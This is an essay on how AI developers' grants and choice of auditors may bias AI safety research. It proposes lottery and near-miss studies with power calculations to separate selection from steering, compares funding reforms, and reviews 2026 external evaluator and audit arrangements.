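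*Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2024) stresses that researchers must declare in advance how they will measure an outcome. This matters especially in AI safety, where the definition of a favourable finding can decide whether funding seems to make researchers harsher or more lenient. The team could have readers score a paper's results separately from its abstract, since a grant might change only what the paper emphasises. At the end of the study, it could also ask every applicant to judge the same few files on a fictional developer's safeguards, which would give an outcome even for people who publish nothing.

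The readers should get papers without author names, acknowledgements or funding statements. Afterwards they should guess which papers had funding. If they guess much better than chance, they were not blind to the funding.

### Just above and just below the line

A near-miss study compares applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. Panel scores depend partly on luck, so the two groups may hardly differ.

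*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 623 who narrowly missed one. The groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 characteristics measured beforehand, such as earlier papers and citations. Among those who stayed in the NIH system, 16.1% of the papers the near misses published in the next five years were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. A safety programme could use the same design and replace citations with the readers' ratings.

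Even close to the line, however, winners have higher scores than losers. Suppose a panel funds everyone who scores above 70, and each extra point goes with a one-point higher chance of a favourable finding, perhaps because the panel likes people who share its outlook. Applicants who scored 70 to 80 will report favourably about ten points more often than those who scored 60 to 70, even if the money changes nobody. The team therefore has to allow for the score:

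Y = α + β × F + γ × Score + ε

Here Y is the rating, F indicates whether an applicant won a grant, and β is the jump in rating at the funding cutoff. Because funding and score rise together, a near-miss comparison needs many more applicants than a lottery to separate their effects, about four times as many if scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cutoff.

The test also relies on funding decisions following the panel's scores. If staff move a few applicants who share the funder's views above the cutoff, the applicants on either side will already differ in how much they agree with the funder.

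### Letting chance decide

In a funding lottery, a panel removes the weak proposals and winners are drawn at random from the rest. Winners and losers then have the same views on average, including views nobody asked about.

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists several funders that have used lotteries to award grants: the European Research Council, the British Academy, Science Foundation Ireland, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand. The New Zealand council began in 2013 with a small scheme for unconventional projects. From 2017 the Volkswagen Foundation used a lottery in a programme for bold ideas, which, according to *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding*, chose 30 to 50 projects a year from about 500 applications. The British Academy has used a lottery for its Small Research Grants since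 2022 and extended the trial to a second scheme in 2024.

These funders mostly wanted to know whether a lottery was fair and practical. The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reports early signs of more ethnic and institutional diversity among award-holders. The Volkswagen Foundation reports that its evaluators also found the procedure could increase diversity.

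The New Zealand lottery has also been used to test how funding affects researchers. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 shortlisted researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.39. The study measured output, not conclusions, but it shows that a funder can fairly compare a lottery's winners and losers years later if it keeps the losers' names.

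How much a grant raises output still affects how far selection biases the record. The example of the hundred researchers assumed that a grant triples output, which is far outside the New Zealand interval. The IZA, an institute for labour economics, also reports a study that found no significant benefit from European Research Council grants for applicants near the threshold. These results may not hold for AI safety, where a grant may pay for computing that a researcher cannot otherwise get. A developer's lottery could measure the effect of grants on output at little extra cost.

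One objection is that a lottery can fund a weak proposal while a clearly stronger one loses. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) describes a method that addresses this. The foundation ranks proposals, estimates how uncertain each rank is, and may draw lots among those too close to the funding line to separate. This protects the best proposals, but if a funder ranks its applicants more confidently, fewer enter the draw and the study is smaller.

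*Lottery before peer review* (2025) describes the other extreme, in which the funder holds the draw first and reviews only the winners' applications. The draw then randomizes all applicants, including those who would have been far from the funding line. But most winners may still fail the review. If only a quarter of them get a grant, any effect of the money will look only a quarter as large when the team compares all the winners with all the losers, so the study will need about 16 times as many people.

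### Which steering the comparison would find

A lottery among good applicants, or a comparison of those who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, estimates steering only for the people compared. Both methods exclude researchers who never applied, who may include the harshest critics, and applicants the panel would always fund or always reject. If a developer's panel ranks applicants partly by how much they agree with the developer, those near the funding cutoff will have middling views, and funding could affect a firm sceptic quite differently.

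Anticipatory adjustment also escapes both designs, because winners and losers have already made the same adjustments by the time of the decision.

Winners differ from losers both in having a grant and in having a developer as their funder. If winners report more favourably, it may be because the money let them run better experiments. A fund with several donors could separate the two effects by giving every good enough applicant the same grant and choosing at random whether it carries a developer's name or a charity's. Any difference would then come from the name and whatever grantees expected to follow from it. This would also be easier on applicants, since nobody would lose a grant by chance, but it would work only if grantees believed the named donor was the real one.

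### Measuring selection separately

The answers collected before the decision show how far the winners' views already differed from other people's. For this comparison, the team needs answers from the winners, the losers and a sample of the wider field.

Suppose 50% of the field is friendly to a developer's approach, compared with 65 of the developer's 100 applicants and 16 of its 20 winners (80%). The friendly share is then 30 percentage points higher among winners than in the field. Self-selection or anticipatory adjustment produced 15 of those points before the panel met, and the panel added the other 15. If the team compared winners only with the field, it would attribute all 30 points to the panel. If it compared winners only with losers, of whom 49 of 80 (61%) are friendly, it would miss the change that happened before anyone applied.

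There is some reason to expect that much of the agreement between funders and researchers arises when researchers decide whether to apply. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered American professors hypothetical grants of random size and length and asked how these would change their research. Realistic changes to a grant moved the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. They concluded that grant design affects who seeks grants more than what recipients do. But the hypothetical grants came from no particular funder, so the study doesn't show how researchers would respond to a grant from an AI developer.

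A gap in researchers' views may produce little or no gap in their findings. In the immigration project, researchers' opinions predicted their estimates poorly. Losing applicants can show how well views predict findings in AI safety, because they went on to work without the grant. If friendly losers report favourable findings 60% of the time and sceptical ones 40%, a 30-point gap in the share of friendly researchers would produce only a 6-point gap in favourable findings. The team should repeat the calculation with researchers' planned methods, which may predict findings better than opinions do.

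### How many researchers it would take

Statisticians usually want a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power) and only a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. For two equal groups chosen by lottery, the number of people needed in each is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% test, 0.84 from the 80% power, and d is the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.85, the largest in the forensic experiment, would take 22 people per group. An effect of 0.5 would take 63, and one of 0.3 about 174.

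The first figure is too optimistic because 0.85 was the difference between two opposing sides. If both sides pushed equally hard, the effect of one side alone would be at most about 0.43, and detecting it would take about 85 people per group.

Actual programmes are smaller than this. The UK AI Security Institute funded 60 of the 101 shortlisted proposals in the first round of its Alignment Project, which leaves 41 possible near misses. If the winners had been drawn by lot from all 101, a study could have detected effects of about 0.57 or larger. But a board chose them on merit, so only a near-miss comparison is possible, and the smallest detectable effect roughly doubles to 1.1, which is larger than any effect in the forensic experiment. The AI Safety Fund's latest round had 11 grantees and, according to the Frontier Model Forum, over 100 proposals. Even if the grantees had been chosen by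 lottery from 100 proposals, a study could have detected only effects of about 0.9 or larger.

Adding more unsuccessful applicants helps only up to a point, because even with an unlimited number of them, a study would need about 87 winners to detect an effect of 0.3. OpenAI's earlier $10 million programme offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million, according to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, so it could have made at most 100 grants and probably made far fewer.

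If people's prior views have a correlation of 0.5 with the later ratings, adjusting for those views cuts the sample needed by a quarter, from 63 per group to about 47. But the study needs twice as many people if half of the variation in the ratings is noise from the readers.

Pooling several programmes would help most. Three draws with 60 winners and 60 losers each would be enough to detect an effect of 0.3. Stafford and colleagues also recommend that funders work together, after calculating that one large British health funder would need more than seven years just to allocate the grants for their example trial. That trial would compare projects chosen by lottery with projects chosen by a panel, so it counts only funded projects and needs 1,320 applications to produce 264 of them. Comparing winners with losers uses everyone in the draw, so 264 applicants could be enough for the same target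 (an effect of 0.4 and 90% power).

Funders have shared application data before. *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science* describes how the Research on Research Institute pooled more than 100,000 applications to six funders in four countries, using a platform that keeps them confidential. A pooled study of AI safety grants would compare successful applicants only with unsuccessful ones from the same programme, and would judge how well each paper agrees with the interests of the developer behind that programme. The average across programmes could still mislead if one developer steers its grantees and the others do not.

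### What could spoil the study

Rejected applicants often find money elsewhere. The NIH grants studied by Wang and colleagues were worth $1.3 million on average, but over the next five years the near misses received only about $0.29 million less from the NIH than the narrow winners. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* suggests that competition among funders may partly explain why NIH grants led to only about one extra publication in five years. In AI safety, a rejected applicant is still a useful comparison if they get a public grant, but not if they get a grant from another developer.

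Rejected applicants who get money from another developer may be the friendliest to developers, so dropping them could make the remaining rejected applicants look too sceptical. It is safer to keep everyone in their original group and adjust the result. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, by contrast, removed 45 of 451 rejected finalists because they had won an award from another funder. Suppose 62% of winners' papers and 50% of rejected applicants' papers are favourable, and a fifth of the rejected applicants found developer money elsewhere. The grant decision then changed whether 80% of applicants got developer money, so the estimated effect on them is the 12-point gap divided by 0.8, or 15 points.

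Rejected applicants may also leave the field. Wang and colleagues estimated that a near miss raised a scientist's chance of disappearing from the NIH system by 12.6 percentage points over ten years. RoRI found a similar advantage among near misses who applied again, but says selection probably explains it, since people whose research has gone well are more likely to reapply. A safety study that followed only those who kept publishing could mistake a difference in who stayed for an effect of the grant decision, which is a reason to include the common task at the end.

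Applicants may exaggerate how friendly they are to the funder. This would not undermine the lottery, but it could hide selection, because winners and losers would all claim to be friendly. An outside body should therefore collect the answers and keep them from the panel, and readers should rate work that applicants published before the call. The team could measure the exaggeration by asking a random half of applicants the questions on the application form and the other half in confidence. If the first half's answers are ten points friendlier, applicants exaggerate by roughly ten points when they think the developer is reading.

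In a small field, winners and losers also talk to each other. If losers pick up a quarter of the shift that the money causes in winners, a true effect of 0.5 will be measured as 0.375, and the study will need 112 people per group instead of 63. Drawing lots among whole laboratories rather than individuals would reduce the problem, but colleagues tend to think alike, so ten people from one laboratory provide less information than ten from different ones. Readers may also recognise a colleague's paper even with the name removed.

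The hardest obstacle may be that the developer holds the data. If it ran the study itself and found steering, it could withhold the result, which would reintroduce the problem of result filtering. The developer would therefore have to give an outside team the full list of applicants before deciding whom to fund, and agree in advance to publication whatever the result. Applicants would also need to consent to follow-up when they apply, since few would want to help the funder after being rejected.

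### How to read the possible results

A finding of no difference would be informative only if the study were large enough to detect the effects that matter. With 63 people per group, an estimate of zero would still have a 95% interval extending about 0.35 standard deviations either way. The table assumes that the team has enough people and that a lottery decided who won grants.

| Views and methods before the decision | Findings afterwards | What it would suggest |
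|---|---|---|
| People who reached the draw friendlier than those the panel rejected | Winners and losers of the draw alike | Selection by the panel, and little steering among people in the draw |
| No difference between people in the draw, those the panel rejected and the field | Winners more favourable than losers | Steering, or better experiments if the losers had no other money |
| People who reached the draw friendlier than those the panel rejected | Winners more favourable than losers | Both selection and steering |
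| All applicants friendlier than the field, but the panel no keener on the friendly ones | Winners and losers alike | Self-selection or anticipatory adjustment |
| Any | Winners' results the same as losers', but their abstracts more favourable | Steering of emphasis |
| Any | Winners more favourable in published papers, but not once unpublished work is included | Result filtering |
| Any | Winners harsher than losers | Better access to flaws, or less need to please developers once the grant is secure |
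| No difference between people in the draw, those the panel rejected and the field | Winners and losers alike | No sign of selection or steering, though adjustment across the whole field could look the same |

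## What each explanation implies for reforms

A reform can protect researchers from their funder, or it can stop the funder from choosing them. In the example of the hundred researchers, half of all findings are favourable before any funding. If grants triple a researcher's output, that share rises to 57% when the developer picks researchers who already agree with it, and to 63% when its money sways sceptics. A rule that ended all pressure would return the 63% to 50% but leave the 57% unchanged. Drawing the 20 grantees by lot from all hundred researchers would return the 57% to 50% but leave the 63% unchanged.

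The table shows how effective each reform would be against each cause if everyone complied with it. In an arm's-length fund, companies pay in and other people choose the recipients. A levy is a compulsory charge on developers.

| Reform | Selection | Steering | Result filtering | Main leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to publish | No | Partly | Mostly | Researchers may hold back results that could cost them the next grant |
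| Grants without conditions | No | Partly | Partly | Grantees hope for another grant or a job |
| Pre-registration | No | Partly | Mostly | Companies can look at their own data first |
| Disclosure | No | No | No | Readers have to make the correction themselves |
| Independent panel for a developer's own grants | Partly | No | No | The developer writes the criteria |
| Arm's-length fund | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Donors can stop paying |
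| Lottery among good applicants | Partly | No | No | Critics may not apply |
| Money reserved for critics | Offsets it | No | No | Somebody has to decide who counts as a critic |
| Levy spent by an independent body | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Developers can lobby over the rate and the rules |

### Protecting the researcher

Suppose a developer gives its grantees full control of their design, analysis and papers, and never contacts them during the project. If 18 of its 20 grantees are friendly, 74% of their findings will still be favourable, because that is what these researchers find without interference. The developer can also truthfully call the work independent, which may lead readers to give it more weight. Philip Morris offered similar terms in its External Research Program while keeping the final say over who got a grant.

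Some funders are known to be reluctant to see unfavourable results in print, and a contract that lets researchers publish without permission removes the funder's veto. An AI developer will still want to withhold trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, so the contract should list those categories. Otherwise, the developer could call any embarrassing result confidential.

A grant without conditions pays the whole sum at the start and requires no interim findings. The developer then cannot end a project whose results are going against the company, as the Sugar Research Foundation may have done with the Birmingham rat study. But the grantee can still hope for a second grant. A developer could end selective renewal by promising never to fund the same person twice. That promise would also rule out long projects, and the grantee could still hope for a job with the developer.

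Pre-registration works mainly against result filtering, and the sponsorship effect in drug trials shrank after journals began to require it. It does not prevent selection, because a researcher who has always used a strict threshold for harm will register that threshold. It also works less well when a company controls the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to the studies of the 2020 US election that Meta ran with academics. The teams had registered their plans, but the researchers on one study disclosed about three dozen departures from theirs. Meta had also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period, and nobody disclosed these when the papers came out.

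Some journals go further with registered reports, agreeing to publish a study before anyone has the results. This should stop the journal and the author from filtering results. But a company that already holds the data can run the analysis privately and offer outsiders only the projects whose answers it likes. An AI developer could do the same with a safety test of its own model. To catch this, a register would have to include the tests a developer runs itself as well as those it invites outsiders to run.

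Strict pre-registration rules can even favour companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that independent researchers often have to reanalyse old data, and some advocates of pre-registration consider it inappropriate for such work. If journals treat all unregistered studies as less credible, they will penalise researchers who have no access to new data.

### How readers respond to disclosure

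Disclosure leaves the findings as they are and relies on readers to correct for the conflict of interest. That requires authors to disclose, and in technology research many apparently do not. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who received its awards or fellowships, while a search turned up only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge its funding. (The two numbers count different things, since one person may have written several papers or none.)

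Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) measured how readers respond to disclosed conflicts of interest in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*. They surveyed leading economists, ordinary economists and a representative sample of 1,500 American adults. Each person read nine short descriptions of research findings in random order and said how much they believed each one. They then learned of a possible conflict and said how it changed their trust. Barrios and colleagues varied the details of the conflict at random.

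On average, trust fell by 28%, but the reaction depended on the conflict:

- A research grant from an interested company reduced trust by 34%, and a consulting fee by 40%.
- If a company had supplied the data and could review the paper before release, trust fell by 52%. If it had waived that right, trust rose by 12%. (The same paper later gives the rise as 17%.)
- If the author had already written a book that took the same position, trust fell by 12%.

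A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee reduced it by only 44%.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Respondents chose from phrases, and Barrios and colleagues counted "somewhat" lower trust as 20% lower and "seriously" lower trust as 50% lower. Only 18% of the leading economists and 8% of the others replied, and they all knew the survey was about conflicts of interest.

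The loss of trust also understates how much less readers value a conflicted paper, because they suspect some conflicts before anyone mentions one. Barrios and colleagues correct for this with a formula in which r is the loss of trust and λ is the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted:

Discount = r / (1 − λ(1 − r))

The calculation uses a λ of 0.39, the share of papers in the *American Economic Review* from 2019 to 2023 that had some potential conflict, and an r of 0.28, the fall in a paper's value when readers learn that it has a conflict. The discount is then 39%, so if readers value a paper without a conflict at 100, they value a conflicted one at 61. When they don't know which kind they are reading, they value it at about 85, and learning of a conflict lowers that by 28%, to 61.

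Barrios and colleagues also checked whether readers reduce their trust by the right amount. They applied their model to results on quantitative easing, where every central bank paper and half of the academic papers found a significant effect on output. The model implied that trust in a central bank paper should fall by 16%, close to the 14.5% in the nearest survey question. But the value they chose for bias implies that only 71% of central bank papers would find a significant effect. If we raise that value until it implies that all of them would, trust should fall by 26%, and the survey respondents look too trusting. The check also treats academic papers as the unbiased standard, which is part of what economists dispute.

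### What doctors and medical researchers do with real disclosures

People may react differently to real articles. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* (Leuz, Malani and colleagues, 2023) studied over 17,000 articles published in seven medical journals between 1988 and 2008. Articles that disclosed industry ties had more than two and a half times as many citations as the others. With controls for author and article quality, they still had 31% more.

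Drug companies may pick strong researchers whose work would have been cited anyway. This other kind of selection is a more likely explanation for the citations than readers rewarding conflicts of interest, which is what a simple comparison would suggest. Leuz and colleagues used two methods to account for it.

The first was a programme at the University of Chicago that recommends important new studies to family doctors. Experts nominate less than 1% of the articles they see, so the nominated articles should all be good. The programme endorsed 132 of 448 nominated articles. An article that disclosed an industry tie was 7 to 10 points less likely to be endorsed. Barrios and colleagues compare these numbers with their own 39% and conclude that the doctors discounted less. But the figures appear to be percentage points, because Leuz and colleagues used a linear model. From a base of about a third,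 a fall of 7 to 10 points is a relative fall of roughly 20% to 30%, which is close to the 28% in the survey.

The second method compared citations to the same article before and after readers could learn of its author's industry ties. Around 2001, leading journals tightened their disclosure rules, and some authors revealed such ties for the first time. Leuz and colleagues took articles that these authors had published earlier, with no disclosure, and matched them with articles by authors who revealed nothing. After the disclosures, citations to the first group fell by up to 7% relative to the second. They fell by about 15% for review articles, which leave more room for judgement, and about 5% for original research. Citations fell more for lesser-known researchers than for famous ones.

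This is good evidence that experts use disclosures, but it doesn't show that they use them correctly, because nobody knows how biased those particular articles were. Disclosure can also backfire. Leuz and colleagues cite a study in which disclosure led patients to trust a source more, and they mention the worry that authors who have disclosed a conflict may feel free to be more biased.

### The right discount depends on the cause

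Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a developer's safeguards are adequate. A friendly researcher reports favourably 90% of the time if they are adequate and 70% of the time if they are not. For a sceptic, the figures are 30% and 10%. (At even odds, these average out to the earlier 80% for the friendly researcher and 20% for the sceptic.) A sceptic is three times as likely to report favourably if the safeguards are adequate, so a favourable report from one should raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 75%. A favourable report from a friendly researcher should raise it only to 56%.

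Suppose the reader learns that a developer paid the sceptic. Under pure selection, the grant did not affect her findings, so 75% is still right. Under pure steering, she reports as a friendly researcher would, so the right figure is 56%.

The difference between the two explanations almost disappears for a reader who knows nothing about the researcher. A favourable report from an unfunded stranger should raise the reader's confidence to about 60%. If the stranger is funded, confidence should rise to 57% under selection, because the grant suggests that the researcher was already friendly, and to 56% under steering. A journalist who cannot judge the researcher can therefore apply much the same discount under either explanation, but an expert who knows the researcher's record and methods needs a different discount for each.

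Barrios and colleagues propose a standard discount on conflicted papers in literature reviews, court cases and promotions. If steering is the cause, that makes sense. If selection is the cause, it would penalise the sceptic who took the money and reported honestly, and it would miss the friendly researcher who uses the same methods without a grant. The discount should then follow the method. Survey respondents seem to have steering in mind, since a grant cost an author almost three times as much trust as a book with the same conclusion. (The grant and the book belonged to studies of different subjects, so this comparison is loose.)

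An unfavourable finding from a funded researcher deserves extra weight under both explanations, because it goes against the expected bias. Readers do not always give it extra weight. In one of the survey's examples, a study used a ride-sharing company's private data and reached a conclusion the industry would dislike, but trust still fell by 13%. Perhaps respondents doubted any data that outsiders could not check.

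The survey also found that economists were more lenient towards conflicts in their own field. When the author of a study of financial trading had received $1 million in consulting fees, financial economists lowered their trust by 15%, compared with 36% for specialists in industrial organisation (the economics of firms and competition). The pattern reversed for a study of supermarket mergers, a topic in industrial organisation. Barrios and colleagues think that people underestimate the bias of their close colleagues. But specialists can also judge the method directly, so if selection explains the agreement, they need to lower their trust less. AI safety researchers who are unconcerned by a colleague's grant from an AI developer could be underestimating bias or sensibly relying on their own ability to judge the work.

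Under result filtering, the studies may be sound, but readers need to know how many are missing, which a funding statement does not show. Authors would help readers more by disclosing the terms on which they got their data or access. Barrios and colleagues want journals to publish these agreements and to reject papers if the data provider could review them for any reason other than confidentiality.

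### Changing who chooses

To reduce selection, someone other than the developer has to choose the researchers. Kirkham (2022), in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, suggests several ways. Companies would fund institutions rather than named individuals. Reviewers with no ties to the company would judge proposals without knowing who wrote them. If a public grant required an industrial partner, the public funder would assign one after the award, so researchers with friends in industry would have no advantage. Kirkham offers these ideas for debate and has not tested them.

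Hiding applicants' names would stop a panel from rewarding people it knows to be friendly, but industrial selection would continue because it works on methods, which a proposal has to describe. An independent panel can also apply a biased rule fairly. If a developer invites proposals for improving its current safeguards, a researcher who thinks those safeguards can never work has nothing to propose, however open-minded the reviewers are.

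An arm's-length fund takes the choice further from the developer, but the fund may still depend on donors renewing their support. Suppose five companies each provide a fifth of the budget every year. If the fund supports research that embarrasses one of them, it could lose 20% of next year's money, and its staff know this even if no donor complains. Donors can reduce the problem by committing several years' money in advance, with no right to withdraw it. People outside the companies should also write the call for proposals, or the donors will still choose the questions.

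Even if grantees of a pooled fund cannot tell which donor to please, they can please all the donors on questions the donors agree about, such as whether it is safe to keep building more capable models.

A government institute runs the Alignment Project, so the project keeps its donors at a greater distance than the AI Safety Fund does. But a government may have its own preferences, as the survey of health-behaviour trials suggested.

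A lottery removes the panel's preferences among the applicants in the draw, but it can draw only from people who applied. In an earlier example, 65 of a developer's 100 applicants were friendly, compared with half of the field. A fair draw from those applicants would give 13 friendly grantees and 7 sceptics. With the grantees' output tripled, 53% of all findings would then be favourable, which is closer to the field's 50% than the 57% under the developer's own choice.

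Reserving money for critics is meant to offset selection by adding a funder that prefers the opposite views. Kirkham's proposal for a heavy overhead charge on industry grants is similar, since universities would spend the proceeds on research that industry is less likely to fund. Suppose the charge equals the grant, so that it pays for 20 more researchers whose output also triples. The favourable share falls from 57% to 54% if the university picks these researchers at random from the people the developer passed over, and to 49% if it picks only sceptics.

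A fund for critics could correct the record more strongly, but whoever set its budget would need to know the size of the original bias. It would also create its own funding effect, because applicants would have a reason to sound critical. A safer version would reserve the money for methods or questions that developers neglect, whatever the results turn out to be. A university could stop counting industry grants when it decides on promotions, as Kirkham also suggests. That proposal is consistent with Holman and Bruner's simulation, in which a public funder improved the field only when it ignored the output that industry had paid for.

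Unlike any voluntary scheme, a levy makes developers pay regardless of what the researchers find, so neither the fund nor its grantees risk their budget by offending anyone. A levy needs legislation, though, and developers would lobby over the rate, the exemptions and who sits on the board. They might also cut their existing grants by the amount of the levy.

### Expertise and the size of the budget

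Developers can reasonably reply that they know which safety problems are urgent, which methods have already failed in private, and who does good work. A panel without that knowledge could waste the money.

Experience in medicine suggests that excluding people with financial conflicts can make qualified experts hard to find. The *New England Journal of Medicine* began refusing reviews or editorials by authors with relevant financial conflicts in 1990, and *The Lancet* did so in 2004. Leuz and colleagues report that both journals later relaxed their bans because they had trouble finding qualified authors. The FDA had the same trouble after it barred doctors with industry ties from its advisory committees. The shortage could be worse in AI safety, where many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for a developer or hope to.

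However, those bans excluded people with conflicts of interest, which an arm's-length fund doesn't have to do. Developers' staff could tell the panel in writing whether a project is feasible or repeats something they have already tried, and the fund could publish their comments. The panel would still get their expertise, but the developer would no longer have a vote. A developer could still get a critic's project rejected by calling it infeasible, but its comments would be public.

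The other objection is that companies will give less if they cannot choose who receives the money. Drug companies provide about two thirds of the roughly $200 billion that the United States spends each year on medical research, according to Leuz and colleagues, so even a modest withdrawal would matter. In AI safety, some developers have given money that they do not control, as OpenAI did with the Alignment Project. Nobody knows how much more they would have given if they had a say in who received it.

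A smaller budget can be worth accepting. Suppose the developer halves its funding when it loses control over who is funded, so the fund supports 10 researchers picked at random instead of 20 picked by the developer. The field's output then falls from 140 studies to 120, and the favourable share falls from 57% to 50%. A policymaker who wants to know whether the safeguards are adequate might well prefer the 120 studies. Someone who wants the safeguards to improve quickly might prefer the 140, since extra work by friendly researchers may still produce useful techniques.

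### Outside evaluators and auditors in 2026

The most prominent recent proposals concern people who check developers rather than people who apply for grants, but selection and steering are both possible there too. A developer that picks its own checker can choose a lenient one, and paying the checker gives the developer a way to make it lenient.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, where they can watch training and talk to staff. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund this work directly and already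 had a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe a precedent for this worry. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, whose accounts it was also supposed to audit, and looked the other way when signs of fraud appeared. They also warn that assessors may rely on regular contracts from one developer, own shares in it or later take a job there. Like Andersen, Accenture has other business to lose, though nothing suggests that it would behave the same way.

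Anthropic's arrangement with METR differs on payment. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. Evaluators are supposed to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the developer or taking its money. Accenture would not meet that requirement, though Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluator with different access and publication rights. METR's terms should prevent most filtering of results and remove one source of steering. But Anthropic still chose METR and decides whether to renew the arrangement, so selection and selective renewal remain possible.

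Evaluators also depend on what employees will tell them. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs may say less, and an honest evaluator would then reach a more favourable conclusion without being pressured.

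On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord does not create a common auditor appointed by the government or set a single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so by default each company chooses and pays its own auditor or evaluator.

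The wording also limits what the auditor looks for. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, auditors will assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company that designed its controls to do too little could still pass. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the quoted clauses don't require publication.

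Illinois has gone further with Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It is the first US state law to require annual outside audits of developers' safety practices. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028 these companies must hire independent auditors, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency will get the full report, and the public will see a redacted summary (National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*).

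Sending the full report to the state is a good defence against result filtering, because a developer can't hide results the attorney general has already read. But the developer still hires the auditor, who checks its compliance with a safety framework it wrote itself.

| Arrangement | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Reporting standards not settled |
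| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not Anthropic | The public, with some redactions |
| White House accord | Left to each company | Left to each company | A committee of the company's board |
| Illinois Senate Bill 315 | The developer | The developer | The state in full, the public in summary |

None of the four has someone else pick the checker. In Gujarat, pollution audits became far more truthful after experimenters changed the rules for choosing, paying and checking auditors. Illinois could do the same by keeping a list of qualified auditors, assigning them to developers, paying them from a pool of developers' fees and having a second team repeat some of the tests.

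A shortage of auditors is one of two things that would make random assignment harder in Illinois than in Gujarat. Chicago Tribune's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the profession the law requires does not yet exist. The bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, Daniel Didech, disagrees and points to small specialist firms and the large accounting firms, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. If only two or three firms can do the work, developers will have little choice of auditor, and assigning auditors at random will change little.

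The second difficulty is that there is no agreed measurement for another team to repeat. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that AI companies and outside evaluators both consider the science far from good enough to ensure that systems always behave as people intend. TechNet, an industry group, objected to the Illinois bill partly because auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. That objection supports creating standards, but it also weighs against letting developers choose the auditor, since allegiance seems to grow with the room for judgement.

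### What to adopt before the cause is known

Nobody yet knows how much of the agreement between AI developers and their grantees comes from selection and how much from steering. A reform that protects researchers from pressure by funders could work well if the cause is mostly steering, but would do little if it is mostly selection. The opposite is true of a reform that changes who chooses the researchers. The obvious answer is to adopt one of each, starting with the less expensive.

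Every developer grant should guarantee freedom to publish, and every funder should keep a public register of the studies it has paid for, including those that produced no paper. These measures would take some staff time and cause some embarrassment, but they would limit result filtering whatever other causes contribute to the agreement. Anyone who later studied the grants could also use the register to count the unpublished results.

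Disclosure also takes little effort, and it should cover access, data and review rights as well as money. It can hurt lesser-known researchers more, since they lost more citations than famous ones after disclosing a conflict. A young researcher who discloses one developer grant may suffer more for it than a professor who discloses ten. Journals should not treat disclosure as a cure, because it leaves readers to correct for any bias when they also don't know whether selection or steering produced the agreement.

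The best starting point for changing who chooses is an arm's-length fund that receives several years' money in advance and has outsiders write its call for proposals. It works against selection and weakens some of the incentives behind steering, so it is useful under either explanation. Developers would lose their vote, however, and the field might lose some of the developers' money. A sensible compromise would be for each developer to put a fixed share of its safety grants, say half, into the fund and keep choosing who receives the rest. The field would keep the developers' judgement for half of the money, and researchers could compare the two halves.

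In such a fund, a lottery among the proposals that the panel cannot rank against each other barely lowers the quality of the funded research, and it would provide the fair comparison needed to measure steering.

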